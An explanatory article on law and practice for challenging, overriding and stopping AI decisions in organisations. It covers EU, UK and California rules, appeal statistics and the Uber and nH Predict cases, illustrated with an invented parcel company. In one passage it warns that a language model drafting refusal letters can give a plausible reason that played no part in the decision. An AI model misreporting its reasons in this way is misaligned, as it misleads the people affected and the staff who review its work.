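# How workers and customers can challenge, override or stop AI systems in organisations

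## What it means to challenge, override or stop an AI system

Organisations use AI systems to refuse claims, rank and discipline workers, answer customers and do work that staff used to do. When a system gets something wrong, the correction usually has to come from a person, whether the customer or worker harmed, a member of staff who notices the mistake, or a manager who can switch the system off. Legislators have begun to require that people can intervene in this way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it restrict fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, and the EU's Platform Work Directive gives rights to people who get their work through digital platforms.

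Researchers tend to discuss challenging, overriding and stopping AI systems as "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines the term as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. This definition describes what staff do well, but it does not obviously include a customer whose claim the system refused, since she does not monitor the system and knows only her own result. It also covers both correcting one result and switching off the whole system, which are very different tasks.

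A *challenge* is a request from a person affected by a decision to have it explained, reconsidered or reversed. An *override* occurs when an authorised person rejects or changes something an AI system has produced or proposed. A *stop* halts an AI system or work it directs, not just one of its outputs. A *handoff* transfers a task from an AI system to a person, along with what the person needs to continue it.

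| Act | Who performs it | When | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The affected person | After learning of a decision | Nothing by itself; someone else has to look again |
| Override | A reviewer or other authorised person | Before an output takes effect, or later during a review | One output |
| Stop | A worker or operator | While the system is running | What the system would have done next, and nothing it has already done |
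| Handoff | The AI system | Partway through a task | Who does the rest of the task |

To override an output, someone has to judge it, for example by deciding that a claim is valid or that a driver did nothing wrong. Stopping a system requires less knowledge, because the person only has to see that things are going badly, and somebody else can work out why. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes this division of labour, in which the person who halts operations brings in others, such as developers, who can change the system.

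The AI Act treats overriding an AI system's output and stopping the system as separate powers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, lists the power to disregard, override or reverse an output in one point. The next point lists the power to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. These rules will apply to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

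### An invented parcel company

A parcel company, invented for this example along with its figures, runs four AI systems. The first refuses 10,000 refund claims a month, and nobody looks at a claim before the refusal is sent. The second flags 400 drivers a month for suspension, and a depot manager has to confirm each flag before the suspension takes effect. The third is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions in other software or in the world towards a goal. It changes delivery routes during the day. The fourth is a chat assistant that answers customers and passes some of them to staff.

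The company has a practical reason to check flags but not refusals. At five minutes a case, 400 flags take about 33 hours of a manager's time each month. Checking the refusals would take more than 830 hours, the work of five or six full-time staff.

### Before the decision and after it

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes *human involvement* from *human intervention* in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. Human involvement is the part a person plays in making a decision before it takes effect. Human intervention is a person's review of an automated decision after it is made, at the request of whoever it affects. For example, a depot manager who considers a flag on its merits before a suspension takes effect is involved in the decision, while a clerk who reopens a refused claim at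 the customer's request is intervening.

The guidance is a draft that was open for comment from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The wording may change, but the distinction between involvement and intervention probably won't, because it comes from the structure of UK data protection law. Involvement determines whether the special rules on automated decisions apply. If a person had a meaningful part in a decision, it is not a *solely automated decision*, and the rules don't apply. Intervention is one of the safeguards that an organisation must provide when the rules do apply. They also apply only to a *significant decision*, one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. Refusing a refund on a cheap parcel may well not count as significant, in which case the company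 reviews it by choice.

An odd result of the UK rules is that a driver whose suspension a manager properly considered has no claim to this particular right of review, because the manager's involvement took the decision outside the rules. The Platform Work Directive, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, requires a human being to take any decision to suspend a worker's account, but still lets the worker ask the platform to review it. That right of review extends to decisions that an automated system merely supported. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

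Whether a decision has meaningful human involvement depends on when a person reviews it. In one example from the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. In another example, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO classes this decision as lacking meaningful involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular customer.

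Spot checks do not provide involvement, because the decisions nobody checks have had none. They are not intervention either, since the affected person did not ask for them. The ICO also wants both involvement and intervention to be real, which means the person reviewing a decision needs training, the relevant data, and authority to change the result. Without these, an organisation gets rubber-stamping, where a person approves what they do not, or cannot, examine.

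Academic writers make a similar distinction between people "in the loop" and people "on the loop". When a person is in the loop, the process produces no output without them. A person on the loop is outside the normal process but can step in to prevent, change or override its output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reserves the term "human oversight" for people on the loop who are prepared to monitor and intervene and are in a position to do so. By that definition, a depot manager who clicks "confirm" 400 times a month is in the loop but may not be providing oversight.

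*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes asynchronous oversight, which happens later still, when people periodically go through logs or audits. If the parcel company audited its suspensions once a quarter, it might well improve the next quarter's flags, but a driver it wrongly suspended in the first week would have gone up to three months without pay by then.

A large recent case concerned whether a human reviewed automated decisions before they took effect. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The accounts were deactivated over suspected fraud and low customer ratings, and the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.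 The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported. An Uber spokesperson replied that the company's policies include human reviews, according to Toby Sterling's Reuters story, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Both statements could be true, since a driver might obtain a human review only after losing access to the app. Such a review would not answer the finding that nobody reviewed the decision beforehand. Uber has appealed, and the courts have not finally ruled.

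The vocabulary varies, so such cases are easy to misread. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the fine, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The ICO would call this an absence of human involvement. When a law or company policy promises "human intervention", the reader has to check when the human would step in.

### Who holds which role

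The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, includes the two most important roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If the parcel company bought its chat assistant from a software firm, that firm is the provider and the parcel company is the deployer. If the company's engineers built the refund system for its own use, the company is both.

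A provider can build a stop button, but the deployer has to tell a dispatcher that she may press it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Inside the deployer, a *reviewer* examines outputs or decisions and can change them. An *operator* runs a system from day to day, like the dispatcher who watches the routing agent. The AI Act uses "operator" differently, as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain. The *affected person* is whoever the decision falls on, here a customer or a driver. *Secure human oversight of AI* notes that the person operating a system may only be a user of it, while someone else oversees it. Several people can also share oversight. In a hospital, for example, one person might monitor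 the system's overall technical performance while doctors evaluate individual outputs.

One worker can hold several of these roles, and the roles can conflict. Suppose a driver operates the routing agent when she covers the dispatch desk on Saturdays. She is also an affected person all week, because the flagging system monitors her deliveries. If she halts her round because the agent has sent her somewhere dangerous, she misses deliveries, which the flagging system counts. A company that grants *stop-work authority*, a standing permission for any worker to halt work they believe unsafe, without reprisal, therefore has to check how its software affects workers who use that authority.

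### One incident and four acts

On a Monday morning a river floods and the police close a bridge. The parcel company's routing agent uses a map that still shows the bridge as open, and it reroutes 60 vans towards it. Drivers who cannot reach an address enter "delivery attempted", the closest code their app offers. The flagging system counts the missed deliveries and flags 25 drivers. The refund system treats the code as proof that the customer was out and refuses 180 claims over the next two days.

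A driver in the queue rings the dispatch desk. At ten o'clock the dispatcher stops the routing agent and sends the vans by another road. This keeps more vans from heading for the bridge, which no appeal could have done, because the first customer complaint doesn't arrive until Tuesday. But she has stopped only the routing agent, and the company's other systems go on processing the missed deliveries and misleading codes already in its records.

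The 25 flags reach the depot manager that afternoon. She knows about the flood and rejects 21 of them. She confirms the other four because those drivers are on loan from another depot and nothing on her screen connects them with the bridge. Her overrides spare 21 drivers a suspension but don't change the flagging system. On Tuesday it flags some of the same drivers again, because Monday's missed deliveries still count towards their weekly totals.

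One of the four suspended drivers challenges the decision and sends a photograph of the closed road. A second manager lifts his suspension. The first manager was conscientious and had real authority, but she got his case wrong because he had evidence she had never seen. This is the best reason to let people challenge decisions even where a person makes every one. The other three drivers do not ask for a review and stay suspended.

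Much the same happens with the refunds, on a larger scale. Fifteen customers challenge their refusals, and a reviewer pays 14 of them. The 165 customers who did not challenge get nothing, although most of their claims probably failed for the same bad reason. A challenge normally affects only the case of the person who makes it. Legislators who wanted challenges to change the system as well had to write that into the law. Under the Platform Work Directive, if a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, changing the automated system or ceasing to use it.

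Meanwhile, a customer whose parcel contains medicine opens the chat. The assistant successfully hands her over to an employee, along with the tracking number and the conversation, so that she doesn't have to explain herself twice. The employee can see the van on a map, but the company hasn't given the employee the power to redirect it or pay a refund. The employee can only offer a link to the refund form, and the system that processes the form will treat the customer as having been out.

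## Deciding which AI decisions people can challenge

Before a company builds a way for people to challenge its AI systems, it has to decide which decisions they can challenge. Data protection law sets a minimum. In the EU, the UK and California, a person's rights over an automated decision depend on whether a system made a decision about them, whether the decision affects them significantly, and whether a human had a meaningful part in it. For some systems, a company has good reason to accept challenges that no law requires.

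### A decision about a person, with a serious effect

The first question is whether the software is making a decision at all, which excludes many cases. The ICO's draft guidance treats a decision as a conclusion reached after some evaluation of personal information. Software that applies a rule a human has already set, such as a shop's payment system rejecting a type of card the shop doesn't take, is not making a decision in this sense. A lettings platform is making one when it assesses an applicant based on their rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour.

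The regulator applied the same idea to hiring. Employers often begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, filtering people out based on their answers does not count as a decision. This is a little uncomfortable, since an applicant who ticks the wrong box by accident is rejected just like one with a low score.

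A small difference in how the parcel company's refund system works can affect whether customers have rights under these provisions. If it only refused every claim marked "delivery attempted", it would arguably be applying a fixed rule, and the customers affected by the flood would have no such rights. But if it also weighs how often a customer has claimed before, it is evaluating that customer.

The second question is whether the decision has a legal or similarly serious effect. A decision has a legal effect if, for example, it refuses someone a benefit or a visa, or fines them. As examples of similarly serious effects, the ICO gives an automatic refusal of online credit and a system that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on predicted productivity. Recommending a film usually does not qualify.

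The same decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all such decisions unless they can confidently identify the people who will be seriously affected. The parcel company might try to identify them by the value of their claims, but a low-value claim can be for medicine that someone needs.

California's privacy rules instead use a list: lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The list covers suspending a driver from work but not refusing a customer a refund. A business can apply a list more easily than a general test, but people harmed by decisions in unlisted fields get no protection.

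### A human with a meaningful part

The special rules don't apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, so most of the argument is about the third question. The ICO expects this involvement in every decision about a person and wants organisations to record it. It also warns that heavy use of profiling makes a system's output harder for a reviewer to question.

California's definition of human involvement requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision. The reviewer must analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

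During the consultation on these rules, critics asked for an explicit requirement that reviewers have enough time and resources. The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected the change in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published response to comments, saying that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. The agency also told businesses that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. As the agency reads the rule, a company cannot comply by giving a manager ten seconds per case, though the agency sets no minimum time.

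### What follows from the answers

| | EU: GDPR Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D | California privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent | Permission with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data | Permission with advance notice |
| Which effects count | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant | Those on a list |
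| What the person can do | Obtain human intervention, give their view, contest the decision | Get information, make representations, obtain human intervention, contest the decision | Opt out beforehand, or in some cases appeal to a human who can overturn the decision; ask how the system was used |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such systems |

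The EU and the UK now take opposite approaches. Under Article 22, a company can automate a significant decision only if one of three exceptions applies, however good its appeal process is. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article for most data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply retroactively.

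A UK company can therefore automate many decisions that an EU company cannot, as long as people can challenge them afterwards. This makes the quality of the challenge route more important in the UK. The older restrictions still apply to decisions that use special category data, such as health information. A company can automate these only if it has the person's explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also contractually necessary or has legal authority.

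To challenge a decision, a person also needs to know enough about how it was made. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in 2025 in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the ruling as a right to a genuine explanation of the logic and results. The company must explain which personal data it used and how, in a way the person can follow, and providing a formula is not enough. It could, for example, show how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a court or regulator must see it and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

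Some of these rules may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published a package of digital reforms that included amendments to the AI Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The package also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The AI Act amendments became law in July 2026 and did not change the GDPR. Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the Article 22 change separately, so a deployer should check its progress before relying on either the present or the proposed wording.

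The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the UK regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November. The Information Commission has replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026), but the regulator still uses the old initials. The position on AI agents is the least settled. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported that the regulator was collecting evidence on how agents make decisions about people, for use in the later statutory code.

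### The nominal reviewer

The third question creates a loophole. A company that has a person confirm its system's outputs can say that the person decides, and so avoid the rules. The parcel company's depot manager needs about 33 hours a month to consider 400 flags properly. If she spends five seconds on each, she finishes in 33 minutes. Either way, the company would record that a manager confirmed every suspension.

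The best evidence that organisations mistake automated decisions for human ones comes from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which spoke to over 30 employers about hiring between March 2025 and January 2026. The employers took part voluntarily. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many were likely making solely automated decisions, though most of them believed they were not. They said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose who went through.

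The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of how a manager could use a hiring tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. She is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked on each one. The rejected candidates, who are the most likely to want to challenge the outcome, may therefore not get a human decision, even though successful candidates in the same hiring round do.

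Because these employers did not think the rules applied, they had not put the required safeguards in place. Many had, however, ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

These findings do not measure how common the practice is. The employers volunteered, and the regulator examined their processes without auditing them or following what happened to candidates. The regulator also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. Still, the regulator found bad practice in the employers' own accounts and documents, though they had little reason to disclose it.

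The UK regulator, the ICO, gives employers two options. They can involve a human meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the required safeguards. According to *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026), many employers will probably need the second option, because the first is often impractical with large numbers of applicants. In one of the regulator's examples, a company receives about 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Admitting that rejections are automated is probably better for candidates too, because they then have a right to contest them.

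Lawmakers and courts have tried to close the loophole in different ways. The EU's Court of Justice addressed one version in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the agency would not have owed her one. A business that sells driver-risk scores to parcel companies should probably expect the same treatment.

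In California, critics warned that businesses would use token human reviewers to avoid the rules, as they said had happened under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They wanted the rules to cover systems that only assist a human. The California Privacy Protection Agency kept the narrower scope, but replied that a business cannot "self-certify out" of the rules. This helps only if somebody investigates, because a worker can see the manager's name on a decision but can't see if she spent only a few seconds on it.

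Colorado's 2024 AI law covers any system that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision, even if a human makes the decision. It offers an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 while they continued to debate its content. A company with customers or staff in Colorado should therefore check which version is in force before designing anything around it.

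### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers override and stop a system and helps them stay aware of their tendency to trust its output too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign capable overseers and to tell people when an Annex III system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

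Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of most kinds of listed system, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so a driver could ask what part the flag played even if his manager had thought hard about it. But Article 86 does not give him a right to a review, so he needs another law or a company policy to get the decision changed.

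The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III fields. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating this as a general pause. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the regulation did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it is doubtful how much anyone can do with Article 86 until those rules apply.

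The Act also has a large exemption for existing systems. Under the amended Article 111, its high-risk rules apply to a system already in service before the starting date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the parcel company operates in the EU and its driver-flagging software is already running, the software could stay outside these rules for years, though the GDPR would still apply.

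### Choosing beyond the legal minimum

The legal tests leave out some decisions that people have good reason to challenge, such as those made by a fixed rule using bad data, or by a conscientious manager who didn't have a photograph of a closed road. A company can decide which ways to challenge a decision it should offer by considering four things about each system. Each affects a different part of the design, so they can't be combined into a single score.

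The **severity** of the harm a wrong decision could cause determines whether a challenge is worth offering and how much effort a review deserves. The company should consider the worst plausible case as well as the average one, because an average over thousands of cheap parcels can hide the much greater harm when a parcel contains medicine.

When a person should review an AI decision depends on how reversible it is. If the company can fully repair a mistake a week later, review on request may be enough. If it can't, someone should check the decision before it takes effect, or the company should delay it. For example, a driver given two days' notice of a suspension can object while he is still earning, although a company would not want to wait if it suspected him of driving drunk.

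A high volume of decisions limits how much a person can check beforehand. It also increases the damage from a single fault, because a wrong rule produces the same wrong answer every time it applies.

**Noticeability**, whether the affected person would recognise an error, determines how far the company can rely on challenges to reveal errors. A customer knows that she was at home when the courier supposedly called, but a rejected job applicant doesn't know how the system scored anyone else. When people cannot recognise mistakes, few complain, and the company may wrongly assume that its decisions are accurate. In these cases, the company has to explain its decisions better and look for errors itself.

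### The parcel company's four systems

| System | Severity | Can the company undo it? | Volume | Would the person notice? | What to offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund refusals | Usually low | Mostly, by paying later | 10,000 a month | Often | Review on request, plus checks on a sample |
| Suspension flags | High | Partly; back pay may come after the rent was due | 400 a month | The suspension, yes; the error, only if told the reason | Proper review beforehand and a second review on request |
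| Routing agent | Usually low, but grave on a dangerous road | Not after an accident | Changes all day | The driver often would | Power to stop it; challenges where routes affect pay or discipline |
| Chat assistant | Depends on the question | Usually, unless a deadline passes | Varies | Often not | Handoff to a person; a route to challenge any refusal |

The company should let customers challenge every refund refusal, without first arguing about which ones are legally significant. In the flood, 15 of the 180 refused customers, or one in twelve, challenged the decision. If customers challenged all refusals at that rate, reviewers would have about 830 cases a month. At 15 minutes each, these would take about 210 hours. Spending even five minutes on every claim before refusing it would take about four times as long.

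If the company relied on those challenges alone, though, it would miss most of the errors. Suppose 2% of the refusals, or 200 a month, are wrong. If one in twelve of those customers objects, the reviewers hear about roughly 17 of the errors. Some of the other customers will have decided that a small refund isn't worth the trouble. The company should therefore also check a random sample of refusals.

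The four wrongful suspensions after the flood justify having a person at both stages, even where UK law doesn't require the second review. If a regulator found that the depot manager had been rubber-stamping decisions, a company that already offered reviews would have at least part of the required safeguards. In the EU, the company would still need an exception to Article 22. Separate employment rules may give drivers further rights.

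Most of the routing agent's choices are not decisions about a person. Nobody needs to appeal when it sends van 12 along a different street because of traffic, and a driver heading for a flooded bridge needs a way to stop the agent rather than an appeal. But if the agent gives the better-paid rounds to drivers with high ratings, it is evaluating them and affecting their income, much like the system that sets the factory worker's shift pay. The company should treat those assignments as decisions that drivers can challenge.

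The chat assistant is the easiest of the four to overlook, because it has no formal power to refuse anything. Suppose it tells a customer that she had seven days to claim when the company's terms allow 28. She has no reason to suspect a mistake, so she gives up, and no refusal appears in the refund system. When the assistant tells a customer she has no claim, the company should therefore treat that answer as a refusal and include a link to the terms and a way to ask for a review.

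## Running an appeal route for customers

When the parcel company's refund system wrongly refuses a customer, her appeal can succeed only if she learns that she can object and what she is objecting to. She must then get her evidence to someone who can change the result, and the answer must come while it is still useful to her.

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards for significant decisions that are solely automated. The company must give the person information about the decision, let them make representations about it, let them obtain human intervention, and let them contest it. These safeguards also suggest a sensible order of work for refusals too small to count as significant decisions. The ICO notes in its draft guidance that people may in practice use the last three at once. A customer who writes "I was at home all day, please look again" has made a representation, asked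 for human intervention and contested the decision, so the company should offer her one form rather than make her choose between three procedures.

### From refusal to remedy

Organisations should tell customers how to object in the same message as the refusal. The parcel company could include a link in its refusal email to a form with the customer's claim number already filled in, and add a phone number for people who can't use the form.

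The message also has to explain the decision in the customer's own case. The ICO does not accept a repeat of the privacy notice, which describes how the system reaches decisions in general. The explanation should cover which factors counted, whether the company profiled the customer, and whether data from another organisation influenced the result. A refused borrower, for instance, might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified.

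When the parcel company rejects a customer's claim after the flood, it could write, "Our driver recorded an attempted delivery at 11.40 on Monday, and nobody was in", so that she knows which fact is wrong. A message saying only "Your claim did not meet our criteria" would give her nothing to answer.

The company can only write the second message if it has kept the right records. The ICO recommends a system that produces an audit trail showing the main steps that determined the outcome and the factors used at each. A company should check for this feature before buying a system, because it may be impossible to add later. If the company uses a language model to draft the messages, it should also check them against the audit trail, because the model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

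Some systems are too complex for anyone to explain every output in full. For these, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) proposes that the organisation instead publish stable principles about what the system does and will not do, send a short, plain-language letter when a decision has significant consequences, and offer a predictable way to have the decision reviewed. A UK company could publish such principles, but it would still have to explain the particular decision to satisfy Article 22C.

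Next, the customer needs a chance to add facts. She might have a photograph of the closed bridge or a recording from her doorbell. The company should ask about the fact that decided the refusal, because a customer given a blank box marked "comments" is likely to write a general complaint. It should not demand proof that she could not have. Nobody can easily prove that a courier did not ring the bell, but the company can look up where its van was at 11.40.

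A person who can change the result then reviews the case. The ICO expects the reviewer to see the original facts behind the decision and anything the customer has sent. The refund system received only the code "delivery attempted", and a reviewer who sees nothing else will probably refuse the claim again. Reviewers' time, training and incentives matter too, and "Making human review able to change the outcome" covers them.

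The company must act on the request without undue delay and within one month of receiving it. It can take up to two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must tell the customer about the extension within the first month and explain why. A customer who objects on 3 March should have an answer by 3 April, or by 3 June if the company takes the full extension. A parcel company has no good reason to take that long over a refund and should set itself a limit of a few days.

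Article 22C's list of safeguards doesn't include a reasoned reply or a remedy, but an appeal route without them is of little use. The reply should address what the customer said. If she sent a photograph of a closed road, she can't tell from "we have reviewed your claim and our decision stands" whether anyone opened it. Abiri cites research on procedural justice which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow. This supports giving reasons, but it also means a company can't treat acceptance as evidence that it was right, because a well-written letter can persuade a customer to accept a wrong refusal.

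The remedy has to undo everything the refusal caused. The parcel company's system weighs how often a customer has claimed before, so the company has to pay the refund and also clear the refusal from her record if it would count against her next claim. Abiri argues that remedies should correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. The ICO more cautiously advises organisations to monitor review results, because frequent changes to decisions may indicate a problem with the system.

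### California's appeal in place of an opt-out

From 1 January 2027, a business in California that makes significant decisions about people without human involvement must generally let them opt out of the automated process beforehand. It can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

National Law Review's *California Set to Implement New Privacy Regulations* (2025) lists the conditions for an appeal route. The business must designate a reviewer who has the knowledge and authority required by California's definition of human involvement, and who must consider any relevant information the person supplies. The business must also explain clearly how to appeal and give people a way to submit information. It must confirm receipt of an appeal within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, or within 90 if it notifies the person of the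 extension.

Businesses will probably prefer the exception because far fewer people appeal than opt out. Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a month and rejects 1,500. If 5% of all applicants opt out, staff have to decide 500 applications from the beginning, but if 10% of rejected applicants appeal, staff have only 150 cases to review.

It is harder to say whether an opt-out or an appeal is better for customers. An opt-out can prevent a wrong decision, but a customer has to use it before she knows that anything will go wrong, and few people study a notice about automated processing while applying for a loan. By the time she can appeal, she knows she has been refused and has a reason to act, but she may already have missed the chance to buy the flat she wanted.

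Outsiders may find it hard to tell how well these appeals work. Businesses that process the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year must compile figures on access and opt-out requests, but National Law Review's list of the requirements doesn't include a count of appeals. A large lender could therefore replace its opt-out with an appeal route, and that provision would not require it to count how many people appealed or won.

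### What the published appeal figures count

The most complete figures come from US health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide coverage under Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. Many treatments need prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must agree in advance to cover them. The table combines figures from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, with figures from KFF's later analysis of large insurers, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 2025 figures cover only standard, non-urgent requests.

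| Programme | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7%, in full or in part | 11.5% | 80.7%, in full or in part |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025, six large insurers | 12% | No figure | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025, large insurers | 14% | No figure | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, 2025, large insurers | 18% | No figure | 43% |

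In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals and won about 380,000 of the appeals. The insurers' own reviewers therefore changed roughly one refusal in eleven, and about 3.6 million went unchallenged. The share of refusals appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019 but is still small.

The drop in the appeal success rate from 80.7% to 67% is not good evidence of a change between the two years, because the figures cover different insurers and different kinds of request. In the 2025 data, an insurer that reports 0% may also have either rejected every appeal or received none, because insurers must publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals.

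These figures do not show how many refusals an AI system made or recommended, because the totals combine refusals by software, by doctors, and by doctors who looked at a software recommendation. KFF thinks that insurers' quick responses, with a median of about a day for standard requests, probably reflect, at least in part, their growing use of AI and electronic systems. The figures describe how appeals work in an industry that uses AI, but they do not measure any AI system's accuracy.

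Online platforms in the EU have to follow a more detailed procedure. The Digital Services Act requires any service that hosts users' content, whatever its size, to tell users why it removed a post or suspended an account, and whether it used automated means to decide. On all but the smallest platforms, users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, although the body's decision does not bind the platform.

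Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse, and report separately on disputes that go to outside bodies. The users in the two sets of figures may differ a good deal, because complaining to the platform can take a few clicks, while only users who care enough will start a second procedure with an outside body. An outside body may also find for a user because the platform never supplied the disputed post, whether or not the removal was right. The notice to the individual user is a better guide to how far AI made the original decision than the totals, which can mix removals by automatic filters with removals by human moderators.

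The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, which legislators did not assume complaints would reveal.

Some AI developers, including Anthropic, publish how many accounts they ban, how many appeals they receive and how many bans they lift. These totals are easy to misread because many banned accounts do not belong to ordinary customers. Suppose a developer bans a million accounts, but a spammer's script created 950,000 of them and nobody appeals those bans. Of the 50,000 people who lose their accounts, 5,000 appeal and 500 get them back. The developer could truthfully report that it reversed 0.05% of all bans or 10% of appealed bans. If it knew which accounts belonged to people, it could also report that 1% of the people it banned got their accounts back.

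A count of bans doesn't show how much AI contributed to the decisions either. Software might have closed an account by itself, or flagged it for an employee who read the conversations. To make its figures useful, a developer should publish separate counts for bans with and without prior human review.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit in Minnesota may eventually establish how far UnitedHealth, an insurer, let an AI system decide. The system, nH Predict, comes from its subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) by Potter, a critic of the insurance industry.

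The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. The plaintiffs filed the case in November 2023 and want to represent other members in a class action.

Judge John Tunheim found that federal law displaced several of the original claims, but he let the plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by using AI. The case therefore depends on what the company told its members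 about who would decide, which makes it relevant to any company that promises human decisions in its terms.

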